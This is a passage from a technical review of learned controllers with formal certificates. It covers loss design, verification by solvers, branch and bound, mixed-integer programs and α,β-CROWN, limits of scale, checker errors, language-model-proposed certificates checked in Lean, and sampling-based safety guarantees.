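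One term in their loss penalises the volume of the computed sets. They trained the robot twice, once with a high weight on this term and once with a low weight. The robot behaved almost identically, but the computed sets were much tighter with the high weight. So among controllers that do the same job, the term seems to select one that can be verified with little compute.

Another term encourages the computed set to stop moving. In one experiment, the set for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, which makes the earlier set an inductive invariant. A calculation over 23 steps therefore gives a guarantee for unlimited time. The method also worked for 20 steps on a quadrotor model with six state variables, from starting positions anywhere in a cube with sides of 1.

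These loss terms are penalties, so training can end with a controller that violates the specification. The guarantee comes only from the final check, as it does for a controller trained without a verifier.

### Conditions that hold by construction

Some conditions don't have to be learned, because the network can be built so that it cannot violate them. Fossil, for example, keeps certain polynomial certificates positive by forcing the output weights to be positive. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) go further in *PolarNet* because they found that positivity alone is not enough.

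For example, V = x² + sin²(πx) is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else. As x increases from zero, V rises to a hump at about x = 0.56, falls into a dip at about 0.90 and then rises again. If a learned controller always moves the state downhill on V, then V′ is negative at almost every state and zero at the hump and the dip, so max(0, V′) is zero everywhere. The loss is as low as it can be, but a run that starts at 0.7 ends in the dip and never reaches the target at zero.

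A sound checker would reject this candidate and return the dip as a counterexample, because the condition requires V′ to be strictly negative. But V′ is zero at the dip, so the dip adds nothing to the loss. Gradient descent therefore does not correct it, and the loop can stall. Requiring a margin, as Zhao and colleagues did, helps, but Zhong and colleagues argue that such remedies reduce the problem without removing it.

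Their network has the form V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is an invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. With one state variable, an invertible Ψ either always increases or always decreases, so V falls until it reaches zero at x = 0 and rises after that. With more variables, Ψ smoothly distorts the space, and V is the squared distance from the origin in the distorted space. Whatever the weights, V is flat only at the target and positive everywhere else. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this design avoided the kind of training failure described above.

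The structure does not guarantee V′ < 0, which depends on the controller and the dynamics, so a checker is still needed for this condition, the hardest one. Zhong and colleagues also prove that every asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function of the form they want, and that PolarNet can approximate it under a mild condition. Near the target, an approximation is not always enough. PolarNet is analytic because it uses tanh units and exponentials, and Liu and Fitzsimmons found a stable system for which no analytic function is a valid Lyapunov function all the way to the target.

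### Are sampled states and counterexamples enough?

When the equations are known, these methods need little simulation or sampling, although Gao calls for more of both. Chang and colleagues started from 500 or 1,000 states and needed no labels or simulated runs, because the equations give V′ at any state. Data become a constraint only when the algorithm has no equations and must estimate V′ from a simulator.

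The choice of training states matters more than their number. The car's grid had 256 points along each dimension, and the same spacing with six state variables would require about 280 trillion points. Chang and colleagues handled the six-variable fan with 1,000 samples plus the counterexamples the solver added.

Chaudhury and colleagues object that it is not obvious which points to sample at each iteration, or how many. Fossil's scattering and climbing is one answer, though its designers seem to have found it by trial and error rather than from theory. The PolarNet example poses a harder problem, because the checker returns exactly the right state but the learner can't use it. So the claim that samples and counterexamples are the data needed is largely right for small systems with known equations, provided the loss turns every counterexample into a correction.

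### How much design work does optimisation take over?

Searching for V and g together is a non-convex problem, so the search can get stuck at a solution it cannot improve locally even though a better one exists. The problem is non-convex because V′ is the slope of V multiplied by the motion that the controller causes, so the unknowns of V and g multiply each other. Chang and colleagues note that this non-convexity prevented polynomial methods from learning an explicit controller and a certificate together. Gradient descent on networks did find pairs that passed a check, usually within minutes on systems with two or three variables. These results support Gao's expectation that optimisation will handle such problems.

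But people still supplied many of the details. Besides the LQR starting point, Edwards and colleagues added a term that rewards the controller for pointing the motion straight at the target. In tests over 60 runs, this term raised the success rate from 80 to 97 per cent, so the proof conditions alone did not guide the search well enough. Zhao and colleagues' most general loss has six weights and eight tolerances, whose values differ from system to system. Chaudhury and colleagues also set their penalty weights by hand.

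Designers now adjust a loss instead of inventing a Lyapunov function. This is still an improvement because it takes less mathematical insight, and a bad choice wastes computing time but cannot produce a false proof as long as the final check is sound. The main weakness is that when the search fails, the engineer can't tell whether no suitable controller exists, the network is too small, or the weights in the loss were wrong. Fossil, for example, stops after 25 unsuccessful rounds, or 100 for some properties, without identifying the cause.

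### What proof-oriented training costs in performance

The certificate conditions don't take effort or comfort into account. In the small system, k = 50 passes the check just as k = 1.5 does, even though it produces an action of 60 at a deviation of 1.2. Zhao and colleagues can cap the actions through the controller's output layer, but the cap also limits what anyone can prove. At x = 1.2 the cubic push is 1.728, so no controller with weaker actions can hold the state there.

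The car example shows most clearly that a verified controller can still perform poorly. The first one stayed within the permitted 5 units of the line, as proved, but tracked the line badly. Requiring a larger safety margin helped, but the error still levelled off above 0.5. Adding loss terms that favour stability then brought the car close to the line, and with tuning the controller performed comparably to an LQR controller. The poor tracking therefore came from an incomplete specification and was not an unavoidable result of requiring a proof.

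Performance seems to suffer little in other studies, though the evidence is thin. Chaudhury and colleagues' wheeled robot behaved almost the same with and without a strong preference for tight bounds. Chang and colleagues show a learned controller that makes the two-link robot oscillate less than LQR does. Edwards and colleagues, however, do not guarantee that their controllers are optimal in any sense, because they look only for a controller that satisfies the property.

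The repaired car's certificate can also easily seem to cover more than it does. Its barrier proves only that the car never strays more than 5 units from the line. The terms that improved its tracking were just penalties during training, so the evidence that the car settles on the line comes from simulated runs.

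## How is a learned certificate checked, and how large a system can be checked?

When the learning loop ends, the controller and its certificate satisfy the conditions at every state tried so far, but the final check has to cover all the other states in the region. For the small system with k = 1.5 and V = x², one line of algebra was enough, because V′ = 2x²(x² − 1.5) and the bracket is negative whenever |x| ≤ 1.2. Nobody can do that by hand for a certificate with dozens of network units, so checking programs compute bounds and split the region into smaller pieces wherever the bounds are too loose.

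### A proof in two pieces

In the small system, the condition to check is V′ = 2x⁴ − 3x² < 0. Suppose a program has to prove this for x between 0.6 and 0.9, and it bounds the two terms separately. The largest value of 2x⁴ is 1.31, at 0.9, and the smallest value of 3x² is 1.08, at 0.6, so V′ is at most 0.23. This bound is correct, but it allows positive values, so it doesn't prove the condition. The actual maximum is −0.82. The bound is loose because it combines x = 0.9 in one term with x = 0.6 in the other.

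Cutting the interval at 0.75 is enough to fix this:

| Piece | 2x⁴ is at most | 3x² is at least | V′ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.31 | 1.08 | +0.23 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.08 | −0.45 |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 1.31 | 1.69 | −0.38 |

Both halves now have a negative bound, so V′ is negative at every state between 0.6 and 0.9. This method is called branch and bound. For the range from 0.1 to 1.2, a program that keeps halving the unresolved pieces ends up with ten pieces in total. The narrowest lie next to 1.2, where the two terms are large and nearly cancel.

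A piece that contains zero never passes, however small it is, because the lower bound on 3x² there is 0 and the upper bound on 2x⁴ is positive. This is one reason Chang and colleagues excluded a ball around the target from their check.

### Why dReal's "no violation" is exact and its counterexamples may not be

Chang and colleagues used dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver that works on this principle. An SMT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. The engineer gives it the opposite of the desired condition, that some state in the region has V′ ≥ 0. The solver discards every piece of the region whose bounds rule this out and splits the rest. If no pieces remain, it returns "unsat". That result is exact because the bound on each discarded piece holds for every state in it.

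Splitting has to stop at some point, so the user sets a small tolerance δ. If the solver cannot discard a tiny remaining piece, it returns "δ-sat", which means that some state satisfies the weaker condition V′ ≥ −δ. That state might still meet the certificate's requirement that V′ < 0. For example, with k = 1.4401, V′ is about −0.0003 at x = 1.2, so the candidate is valid there. With δ = 0.001, dReal may still return x = 1.2 as a counterexample.

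A false counterexample is harmless during training, but in the final check it leaves the candidate without a proof. The engineer then has to choose a smaller δ, which makes the check take longer, or train a candidate with more margin. Near the target, no candidate has enough margin. Even with k = 1.5, V′ is above −0.001 at every state within 0.018 of zero.

The other difficulty is speed. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) call the final check the main computational bottleneck in learning barrier certificates. They attribute this to the size of the network and the number of state variables, and say SMT solvers scale poorly with both.

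### Turning the network into a mixed-integer program

A ReLU unit, w = max(0, y), has only two straight pieces, and Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used this to check networks without any approximation. If y lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, they add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. For a plain ReLU, the unit then becomes four linear inequalities:

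w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ U·b, w ≤ y − L·(1 − b).

The second and fourth inequalities force w = y when b = 1, and the first and third force w = 0 when b = 0. An optimiser for mixed-integer programs (linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) then searches for the state that most violates the Lyapunov conditions. If the largest violation is zero, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the optimiser returns the worst counterexample, which is more useful for training than an arbitrary one.

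Each unit adds one such variable, so in the worst case the work doubles with every unit. In practice the optimiser skips most combinations. It lets the undecided variables take any value between 0 and 1, and drops a branch if even this easier problem has no violation larger than the largest found so far.

The method requires everything, including the dynamics, to be piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues trained another network to approximate the equations of motion and proved stability for the approximation. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, they then simulated the original equations from 10,000 random starting states. The learned controller reached the target from 9,996 of them, and an LQR controller from 8,078.

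They also certified a full quadrotor with twelve state variables. Here the imitation was less accurate, with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶, because a better one would have needed a network too large for the optimiser. On the original equations, V sometimes rose during a flight, which the certificate rules out only for the imitation. Every simulated flight still reached the target, but the proof does not guarantee that outcome on the original equations.

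### Bounding with lines instead of numbers

The bound in the small example was loose because the calculation treated the two terms as unrelated, although both depend on x. A program can keep track of that dependence by bounding each term with a straight line in x. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the curve 2x⁴ lies below its chord, which runs from 0.26 to 1.31. The curve −3x² lies below its tangent at 0.75, which runs from −1.01 to −2.36. The sum of the two lines runs from −0.75 to −1.05, so V′ is at most −0.75. This bound is close to the true maximum of −0.82 and proves the condition without splitting the range. For the range from 0.1 to 1.2, five pieces are enough instead of ten.

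The verifier α,β-CROWN does this for whole networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains it for control engineers. The program writes the complete condition, including the controller, the dynamics and V, as a chain of simple operations. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with a line above it and a line below it, until only the state variables are left. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The program also has bounding lines for sines and bounding planes for products, so the dynamics don't have to be approximated by a neural network.

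A typical run goes through three stages:

1. A gradient search looks for a counterexample, because finding one early saves the rest of the work.
2. If it finds none, the program computes a single bound over the whole region.
3. If that bound is inconclusive, the program splits the region and bounds the pieces, tens of thousands at a time, on a graphics processor. It usually cuts along the variable that affects the bound most, which is the one with the largest slope times width.

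The run ends with "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

Continuous-time certificates are harder to bound because V′ multiplies the dynamics by the gradient of a network, which is itself a product of the slopes of all the layers. Vertovec and colleagues bound each of these products between planes, layer by layer, and refine the pieces where the result is inconclusive. They report verifying larger barrier networks than SMT-based tools could.

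Li and colleagues describe a continuous-time proof that V falls wherever it lies between two levels c₁ and c₂, and that no run leaves the box through a face while V is at most c₂. Every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ therefore enters the small set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The proof leaves out the centre, so, like Chang and colleagues' check, it does not establish convergence to the target.

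### Checking only the states that matter

The progress since 2021 came only partly from a faster program. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also changed the condition to be checked.

Verifiers work on boxes, but a region of attraction is usually a set V < ρ with some other shape. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, and then kept the largest set V < ρ that fits inside it. This asks for too much, because states in the corners may never reach the target. It also certifies too little. Yang and colleagues require every state in the box to meet one of two conditions:

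- V falls by a fixed fraction in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.
- V ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the region being certified.

In one of their examples, a system has two state variables, every step shrinks both by 10 per cent, and V is the squared distance from the target. The whole square from −1 to 1 is a region of attraction, but the earlier method certifies only the largest disc inside it, which covers 79 per cent of the area. The largest ball fills only 8 per cent of the box with six variables and 0.03 per cent with twelve.

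Under the earlier condition, a simple gradient search kept finding violations while the planar quadrotor's controller was being trained, so there was nothing worth verifying. Under the new condition, training succeeded and α,β-CROWN proved the result in 1.1 hours. The gradient search supplied the counterexamples during training, and the verifier ran only afterward.

Yang and colleagues also timed α,β-CROWN against a mixed-integer verifier on certificates that the other method had trained. α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds on a cart-pole with four state variables, while the mixed-integer verifier took 448. On an aircraft model with six, the times were 217 and 1,935 seconds. The mixed-integer verifier was slightly faster on a pendulum, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its 11 seconds starting up.

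### How large are the systems?

These are the largest systems in five of the studies. Dai and colleagues' time includes training, while the others are for checking only:

| Study | Method | State variables | Hidden units | Time | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: ducted fan | dReal, relaxed conditions | 6 | Certificate network only | 51 (probably seconds) | Almost always linear in this study |
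| Zhao and colleagues: slower of two systems | SMT solver | 3 | Controller 5, certificate 10 | 101 min | Network |
| Zhou and Tripakis: point steered to a goal | Two-part check of a given set | 2 | Controller 2,048 | 1.9 s | Network |
| Dai and colleagues: full quadrotor | Mixed-integer program | 12, with imitated dynamics | Controller 24, certificate 36, dynamics 20 | 65.7 h | Network |
| Yang and colleagues: planar quadrotor with lidar | α,β-CROWN | 8 | Controller 16, state estimator 16 | 8.9 h | Network |

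The controllers with the most state variables have a couple of dozen units. That is very small by machine learning standards, although a small network can make a quadrotor hover.

The test problems in the field are also small. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 233 benchmark entries from fifteen papers and an existing test suite. Removing duplicates, close variants and cases outside their scope left 80 distinct systems, only seven of which had five or more state variables. They argue that researchers have chosen benchmarks to suit the solvers rather than the needs of engineers. If so, high success rates on these benchmarks are weak evidence that the methods work on larger systems.

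### Why state variables cost more than network units

Yang and colleagues' timings show the difference. Their path-following vehicle has two state variables, its controller and certificate have 72 hidden units in total, and the check took 39 seconds. The planar quadrotor has six state variables, a controller with 16 units and a simple quadratic certificate, and its check took about a hundred times as long. The dynamics and the regions also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the smaller network did not make up for the extra variables.

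A larger network makes each bound slower to compute and usually somewhat looser. Each extra state variable multiplies the number of pieces. If every variable needs ten pieces, as x did in the small example, six variables need a million and twelve need a trillion. Verifiers use fewer pieces than this because they split only where a bound fails, but the number still grows because difficult surfaces, such as the edge of the region of attraction, also gain dimensions and take more pieces to cover.

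Mixed-integer programs are an exception, because they branch on the network's units instead of dividing the state space. In Dai and colleagues' work, the limiting factor was network size.

### What would dividing the system gain?

If a system consists of parts that influence each other only weakly, an engineer can check the parts separately. Take two copies of the small system with k = 1 that push on each other:

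x′ = x³ − x + cy, y′ = y³ − y + cx.

To show that x and y both stay between −0.9 and 0.9, we can treat y as an unknown disturbance in that range. At x = 0.9, the rate of change of x is then at most −0.171 + 0.9c, which is negative as long as c is below 0.19. By the same argument, the rate is positive at x = −0.9, and the same bounds hold for y. Neither state can therefore be the first to leave the range, so both stay inside it.

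For a ring of twelve such parts, each pushed by one neighbour, this takes twelve checks with two variables each. With ten pieces per variable, that makes 1,200 pieces in total, compared with a trillion if all twelve variables were checked together.

Separate checks can fail on a safe system, because each check has to cover the worst case for the neighbouring part. If the second equation becomes y′ = y³ − y − cx, the two coupling terms cancel in the rate of change of x² + y², so every run that starts within 0.9 of the origin stays there, whatever c is. The separate checks still fail once c reaches 0.19. Dividing the system therefore suits fleets of vehicles or power networks better than a single aircraft, in which tilt, speed and position all depend strongly on each other.

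Zhou and Tripakis's two-part check does not bring this gain, because both of its parts still involve all the state variables.

### From a lidar to a camera

Most of these proofs assume that the controller knows the exact state, but a real machine has to estimate it from sensors. Yang and colleagues came closer to real conditions with their second quadrotor, which uses a second network to estimate the state from six distances. A lidar measures these distances with laser beams, and each one is the height divided by the cosine of the beam's angle, capped at 5 metres.

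A quadrotor controller that works from sensor readings has to estimate the state, and the estimate can be wrong. The proof therefore has to include the estimation error as well as the state, which doubles the number of variables from four to eight. The check took 8.9 hours and covered only heights within 0.1 metres of the target, with similarly tight limits on the other variables. Yang and colleagues describe the result as the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor controlled from sensor readings.

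None of these proofs covers a controller that acts on camera images. The main obstacle is that a verifier would need a formula that turns the state into an image, as the cosine rule turns height into distance. For a camera, that formula would have to include the lighting and every object in view. Even if a good rendering program replaced the formula, the bounds would pass through a very long calculation and would probably become too loose to use. The number of pixels is a smaller problem, because the verifier could still split the state space rather than the space of images. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work, and Gao also listed raw camera input as an open question.

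### Can the checker itself be wrong?

A verifier whose method is sound can still report a false proof, because computers round numbers. If a bound on V′ should be +10⁻⁹ and rounding turns it into −10⁻⁹, the program accepts a piece that it should have split. Careful implementations prevent this by rounding every bound in the unfavourable direction. Fast optimisers and programs for graphics processors typically use ordinary arithmetic instead.

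Dai and colleagues accepted violations of around 10⁻⁶ for this reason. Their condition has a margin that limits the effect of such violations, because V must fall by at least a fixed fraction of its value at every step. If the fraction is 0.1, a violation of 10⁻⁶ allows V to rise only where V is below 10⁻⁵, which is very close to the target. A certificate that passes with no margin deserves less trust.

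Programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. Yang and colleagues' speed comparison used an aircraft model from a paper that had reported a verified controller for it. The verifier was supposed to check every state in which all six variables were within 1 of the target and at least one was 0.1 or more away. The code instead required all six to be at least 0.1 away, so the verifier examined only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of the intended region.

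Yang and colleagues found the error when they read the code. The verifier had worked properly but had checked the wrong set of states. After the developers corrected the error, training on this model no longer finished successfully.

Cao and colleagues ran five existing tools on the 51 benchmark systems that at least one of the tools supports. Together, the tools verified 19 systems under their own conditions, some of which exclude the area around the target or accept a δ-sat result. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the 19 certificates under the exact conditions, only 11 passed.

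The other eight systems may still be stable. Four of the rechecks ended in δ-sat, which is inconclusive, and the other four certificates came from a tool for polynomials and failed the stricter test. Fossil, which had done well on its developers' benchmarks, verified only 8 of 49 systems, and 5 of those passed the recheck. Vertovec and colleagues' method verified 4 of 8, and all 4 passed. Abate is an author of both tools and of this comparison, so the low figures for Fossil do not come from a rival group.

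### Certificates from a language model

Cao and colleagues' own tool, LLM2Cert, uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of training a network. The model proposes formulas for the certificate and, where the system needs one, the controller. The model does not have to be trusted, because other programs verify every condition. SMT solvers get 30 seconds for each condition they can handle. The remaining conditions go to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The language model also writes the Lean proofs, but it cannot alter the statement to be proved.

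One of the examples has two state variables and a controller with two actions:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₁, x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

Runs start within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²) and a certificate equivalent to B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The solvers quickly confirmed that the actions stay within their limits, that B ≤ 0 at every starting point and that B > 0 throughout the disc.

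None of the solvers could verify the last condition, that B falls wherever it is zero. Two of them cannot handle a cosine, a third ran out of time, and dReal needs explicit limits on the variables, which this problem does not state. Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof. On the circle B = 0, the two actions contribute at most −1 to B′, the cosine term at most 0, and everything else at most 0.7, so B′ is at most −0.3.

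LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems in Cao and colleagues' extended benchmark. It verified 57 with the SMT solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. In a second test, on the 81 successful certificates, the solvers did better on polynomial systems and Lean did better on the rest. The solvers confirmed all 41 polynomial certificates in an average of 1.65 seconds, while Lean confirmed 30 and took more than eight minutes for each. Of the other 40 certificates, Lean confirmed 34 and the solvers 18.

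These results do not carry over directly to learned controllers, because LLM2Cert's certificates and controllers are short formulas, whereas a Lean proof about a neural network would have to go through every unit. However, Cao and colleagues cite recent projects that define neural networks in Lean and check bounds on learned controllers there.

Even within LLM2Cert, solvers that Lean does not check settled 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 certificates. Lean also detects only errors in the proof. If someone had given it the aircraft model with the wrong region, it would have accepted a correct proof that covered 53 per cent of the states.

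## What can be guaranteed without a model of the system?

Branch and bound needs a formula for the dynamics because it computes bounds on V′ over whole regions of states. A realistic driving simulator provides no such formula. An engineer can only enter a state and an action and read off the next state, and with recordings from a real vehicle, the engineer cannot even choose the state. Gao's second shift, from all-or-nothing guarantees to quantified risk, concerns systems like these. According to Gao's slides, the success of certificates with known equations made his group "more bold" and led it to try learning without the equations.

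Without equations, V′ has to come from samples. Two consecutive states s and s′, a time Δt apart, give the estimate

V′(s) ≈ (V(s′) − V(s)) / Δt.

In the small system with k = 1.5 and V = x², a run that starts at 1.2 reaches about 1.192 after 0.1 time units. The estimated derivative of V is therefore −0.20, while the true derivative at 1.2 is −0.17. The formula gives the average of V′ over the step, so a rise in V that lasts less than a step may not appear in the data.

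### Lyapunov functions with small exceptions

*Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) builds this estimate into reinforcement learning. In each round, the current policy runs the system and the program stores the states. Gradient descent then adjusts a second network, the Lyapunov critic V, so that V is positive at the stored states and falls from each state to the next. Finally, the program updates the policy using the ordinary reward plus a penalty for actions after which V rises. The critic doesn't depend on the reward, so engineers can reward speed or comfort without changing what counts as stable.

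A critic trained like this will probably break the Lyapunov conditions at some states. Chang and Gao therefore rely on a theorem by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky about "almost Lyapunov functions". It concerns the states where V lies between two levels c₁ and c₂. V must fall at a minimum rate there, except in some violating regions, where it may fall more slowly or even rise a little. If the volume of each separate region is at most some sufficiently small ε, every run that starts between the levels with V < c₂ − r stays below c₂ and ends up where V ≤ c₁ + r. The margin is

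r = h·ε^(1/n) + g·ε,

where n is the number of state variables and h and g are constants that depend on the system.

The theorem works because a region of small volume cannot contain a large ball, so every state in it is close to a state where V falls fast enough. Runs from neighbouring states also stay close together for a while. But the volume must be much smaller as the dimension n grows. A cube with sides of 0.1 has a volume of 0.01 in two dimensions and 10⁻¹² in twelve.

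Chang and Gao compared their method with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and with an earlier method that derives V from a cost function. The standard algorithms let a pendulum fall and swung it up again from the other side, while both Lyapunov methods brought it upright without a fall. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the new method learned to follow a horizontal path, but the earlier Lyapunov method did not learn a working controller. In the car experiment, all the controllers followed the training path, but Chang and Gao report that theirs also generalised well to a new one.

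The evidence for stability is a set of plots showing where V decreases. Chang and Gao don't report the size of the violating regions or the value of ε that the theorem would allow, so a reader can't confirm that the regions are small enough. For the quadrotor, a fine grid over all twelve variables would have too many points to check, so the check presumably covered only a slice of the state space.

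### Barriers with gaps

In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) start with a finished controller, a network with two layers of 128 units that steers a car along a track. They then train a barrier network B for it using only simulator runs.

The training needs examples of safe and unsafe states. Qin and colleagues count a state as safe if the trained car passed through it on runs that began near the centre of the track. They label a randomly drawn state unsafe if most of its nearest neighbours are not counted as safe. An "unsafe" state is therefore one unlike those the car passed through on those runs, not necessarily one where it would crash.

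To check the barrier, the program covers the boundary B = 0 with small cells. In each cell, it computes a rigorous bound on the slopes of B from the network's weights. It also bounds the car's motion from a few simulator queries around the cell's centre, assuming that the motion changes almost linearly within the cell. A cell passes if these bounds imply that the car moves inward everywhere in it. The program adds states from failed cells to the training set. Qin and colleagues call B an ε-barrier if the failed cells cover at most a fraction ε of the boundary.

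| Simulator | Speed | Variables in the barrier | Retraining rounds | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car that cannot skid | 30 m/s | All 3 | 50 | 99.05% |
| Car with sideways slip | 10 m/s | 2 of 5 | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS, a racing simulator | 20 m/s | 2 | 587 | 91.14% |

For the car with sideways slip, more than half of the boundary failed before retraining. On TORCS, 587 rounds of 45 seconds each come to about seven hours.

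Qin and colleagues state that the relaxed condition "no longer implies safety in the standard sense", because the car can leave through the gaps. The percentages also don't give the probability that a run leaves. If the bends of a track always push the car towards the same part of the boundary, and that part is in the uncertified 9 per cent, every run could leave. But a cell may have failed only because the bounds were loose, in which case no run leaves through it.

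The two barriers with two variables use only the car's distance from the centre line and its angle to the track. For the speed and the other missing variables, the program takes the values from the most similar recorded state. A certified cell therefore covers a car at the recorded speeds, but one that arrives faster at the same place and angle might still slide off. Qin and colleagues justify the shortcut by observing that the missing variables varied little near the boundary.

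The neural controller left the safe region less often than either of two conventional controllers. This is weak evidence about which controller is safest, because the safe region was based on the neural controller's own runs.

### Why a clean random sample does not bound unsafe runs

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) sorts the guarantees that data can support by whether they rest on statistics, a limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes from state to state, or known structure in the equations.

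The simplest statistical guarantee comes from checking a finished certificate at N random states that played no part in training. The zero-failure bound for whole runs applies here too, with single states as the trials. If all N states pass, the share of states that violate the condition is below ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ε.

For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.000001, this gives 13,816 states, regardless of the number of state variables. But finding no violations in a sample of states is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in a sample of runs.

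In the small system with k = 1 and starts between 1.1 and 1.2, every run reaches the unsafe set |x| ≥ 2. Suppose training produced a barrier B that is −1 below x = 1.5 and +1 above x = 1.5001, with a straight line in between. A valid proof could use the condition that B never rises along a run. This condition fails only in the band between 1.5 and 1.5001, because B is flat everywhere else. If the random states come from the range 0 to 2, only one in 20,000 lies in the band, and all 13,816 samples miss it with probability 0.5. When they do, the engineer correctly concludes that fewer than 0.1 per cent of states violate the condition. But every run crosses the band on its way to the unsafe set.

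*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) applies a sampled check to policies already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. To build a candidate for V, it adds a correction from another network to the value function, an estimate of long-run performance from each state that these algorithms usually learn anyway. But in some tasks V cannot fall at every step. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing back and forth before it can reach the top.

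They therefore require only that a weighted average over the next M states lies below the current value:

(1/M) · Σ σᵢ·V(xᵢ) < V(x), where the weights σᵢ average at least 1.

The left side can be smaller than V(x) only if at least one of the next M states has a lower value than V(x). Repeating the argument from that state shows that V keeps reaching new lows. As in k-induction, the proof can look several steps ahead, so V doesn't have to fall at every step. In one linear example, the optimal controller is stable whenever the discount factor, which sets the weight of future costs, is above 0.33. The one-step method used for comparison can prove this only above 0.81, and using two steps lowers that limit to 0.62.

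The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for each of three pendulum policies, and at all 1,000,000 for each of two policies that swing up a pole on a cart. A third cart-pole policy failed to stabilise the pole from some starting states. With β = 0.000001, a million sampled states without a violation put the share of violating states below 0.0014 per cent. Long and colleagues call this certification, but it is good evidence rather than a proof. They obtained formal proofs only for controllers trained together with a certificate, for systems with known equations and up to six state variables. For these controllers, looking three steps ahead instead of one doubled the certified region for the pendulum but enlarged it by only 10 per cent for a planar quadrotor.

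### Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction

The bound for fresh states does not hold if the engineer chose the certificate using the same states. Scenario optimisation corrects for this. Suppose the engineer fixes V = x² and picks the smallest k for which V does not rise at any of N random states between −1.2 and 1.2. Only the state farthest from zero determines k, and the others work like fresh tests. Because k is the only unknown, the required N is still about 13,800.

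In a convex problem with d unknown numbers, at most d samples decide the solution. The probability that more than a share ε of states violates the condition is then at most

Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With 20 unknowns and the same ε and β, N rises to about 49,000. A polynomial certificate for a fixed controller can fit this form. Training a neural network is not convex, and its result may depend on any number of the samples, so a network needs fresh states for its final check. If it fails and the engineer retrains it on the violations, those states are no longer fresh either.

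Scenario optimisation still counts violating states, so a thin band of them can defeat it too. Conformal prediction can avoid this by scoring each whole run, for example by the largest |x| it reaches within ten time units. An engineer runs the loop from 99 random starts and notes the highest score. If the next start comes from the same distribution, the new run is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so its score has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the old maximum. This bound requires no certificate and no assumptions about the network or the dynamics.

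The 1 per cent is an average over all the batches of 99 runs that the engineer might have drawn. There is up to a 37 per cent chance of drawing a batch whose maximum is so low that the true rate of exceeding it is above 1 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 299 runs, which is again the zero-failure bound. An engineer can also measure how far a rough model's predictions are from the real runs, and widen the model's reachable set by the resulting margin. If the widened set avoids the unsafe states, the next run is safe with at least the chosen probability.

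### Certainty from a grid

The misleading barrier jumped by 2 within a distance of 0.0001. A limit on steepness rules out such jumps. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states a distance d apart differ by at most L·d.

In the small system with k = 1.5, V′ has a Lipschitz constant L below 2 between 0.6 and 0.9. One measurement at 0.75 gives V′ = −1.05. Every state in the interval is within 0.15 of that point, so V′ is at most −1.05 + 2·0.15 = −0.75 throughout, and one sample is enough to prove the condition there. The range from 0.1 to 1.2 takes about 110 evenly spaced samples, because L rises to 6.6 and V′ is close to zero at the lower end. A program given the equations covered the same range with five pieces.

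With more variables, the grid soon becomes too large. At 20 points per axis, six state variables need 20⁶ = 64 million points, which a simulator running a million queries per second would finish in about a minute. Twelve variables need about 4 × 10¹⁵ points, which would take the same simulator about 130 years.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of samples by using an uneven grid. The method connects the sampled states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and makes B linear on each one. The condition must hold at every corner with a margin that grows with the size of the triangle, the steepness of B and the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The triangles can therefore be large except where the condition nearly fails. The optimisation enforces these conditions directly instead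 of penalising violations, so a solution needs no separate check.

In one of Strong and colleagues' examples, the safe set was larger than the one from a simple Lyapunov function based on the equations. But both examples have only two state variables, and they note that the usual way of building the triangles becomes difficult beyond six dimensions. The margin also excludes any safe set where some state on the boundary stays on the boundary. For example, the method could not return |x| ≤ 1 for the small loop with k = 1, because a state that starts at 1 stays at 1.

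The whole guarantee depends on L. An engineer can compute the steepness of B from its weights, but has to assume the constant for the dynamics of a black-box system. An estimate from data is the steepest change between sampled states, which may be too low if, for instance, a tyre starts to slip between two of them.

### Fitting a model first

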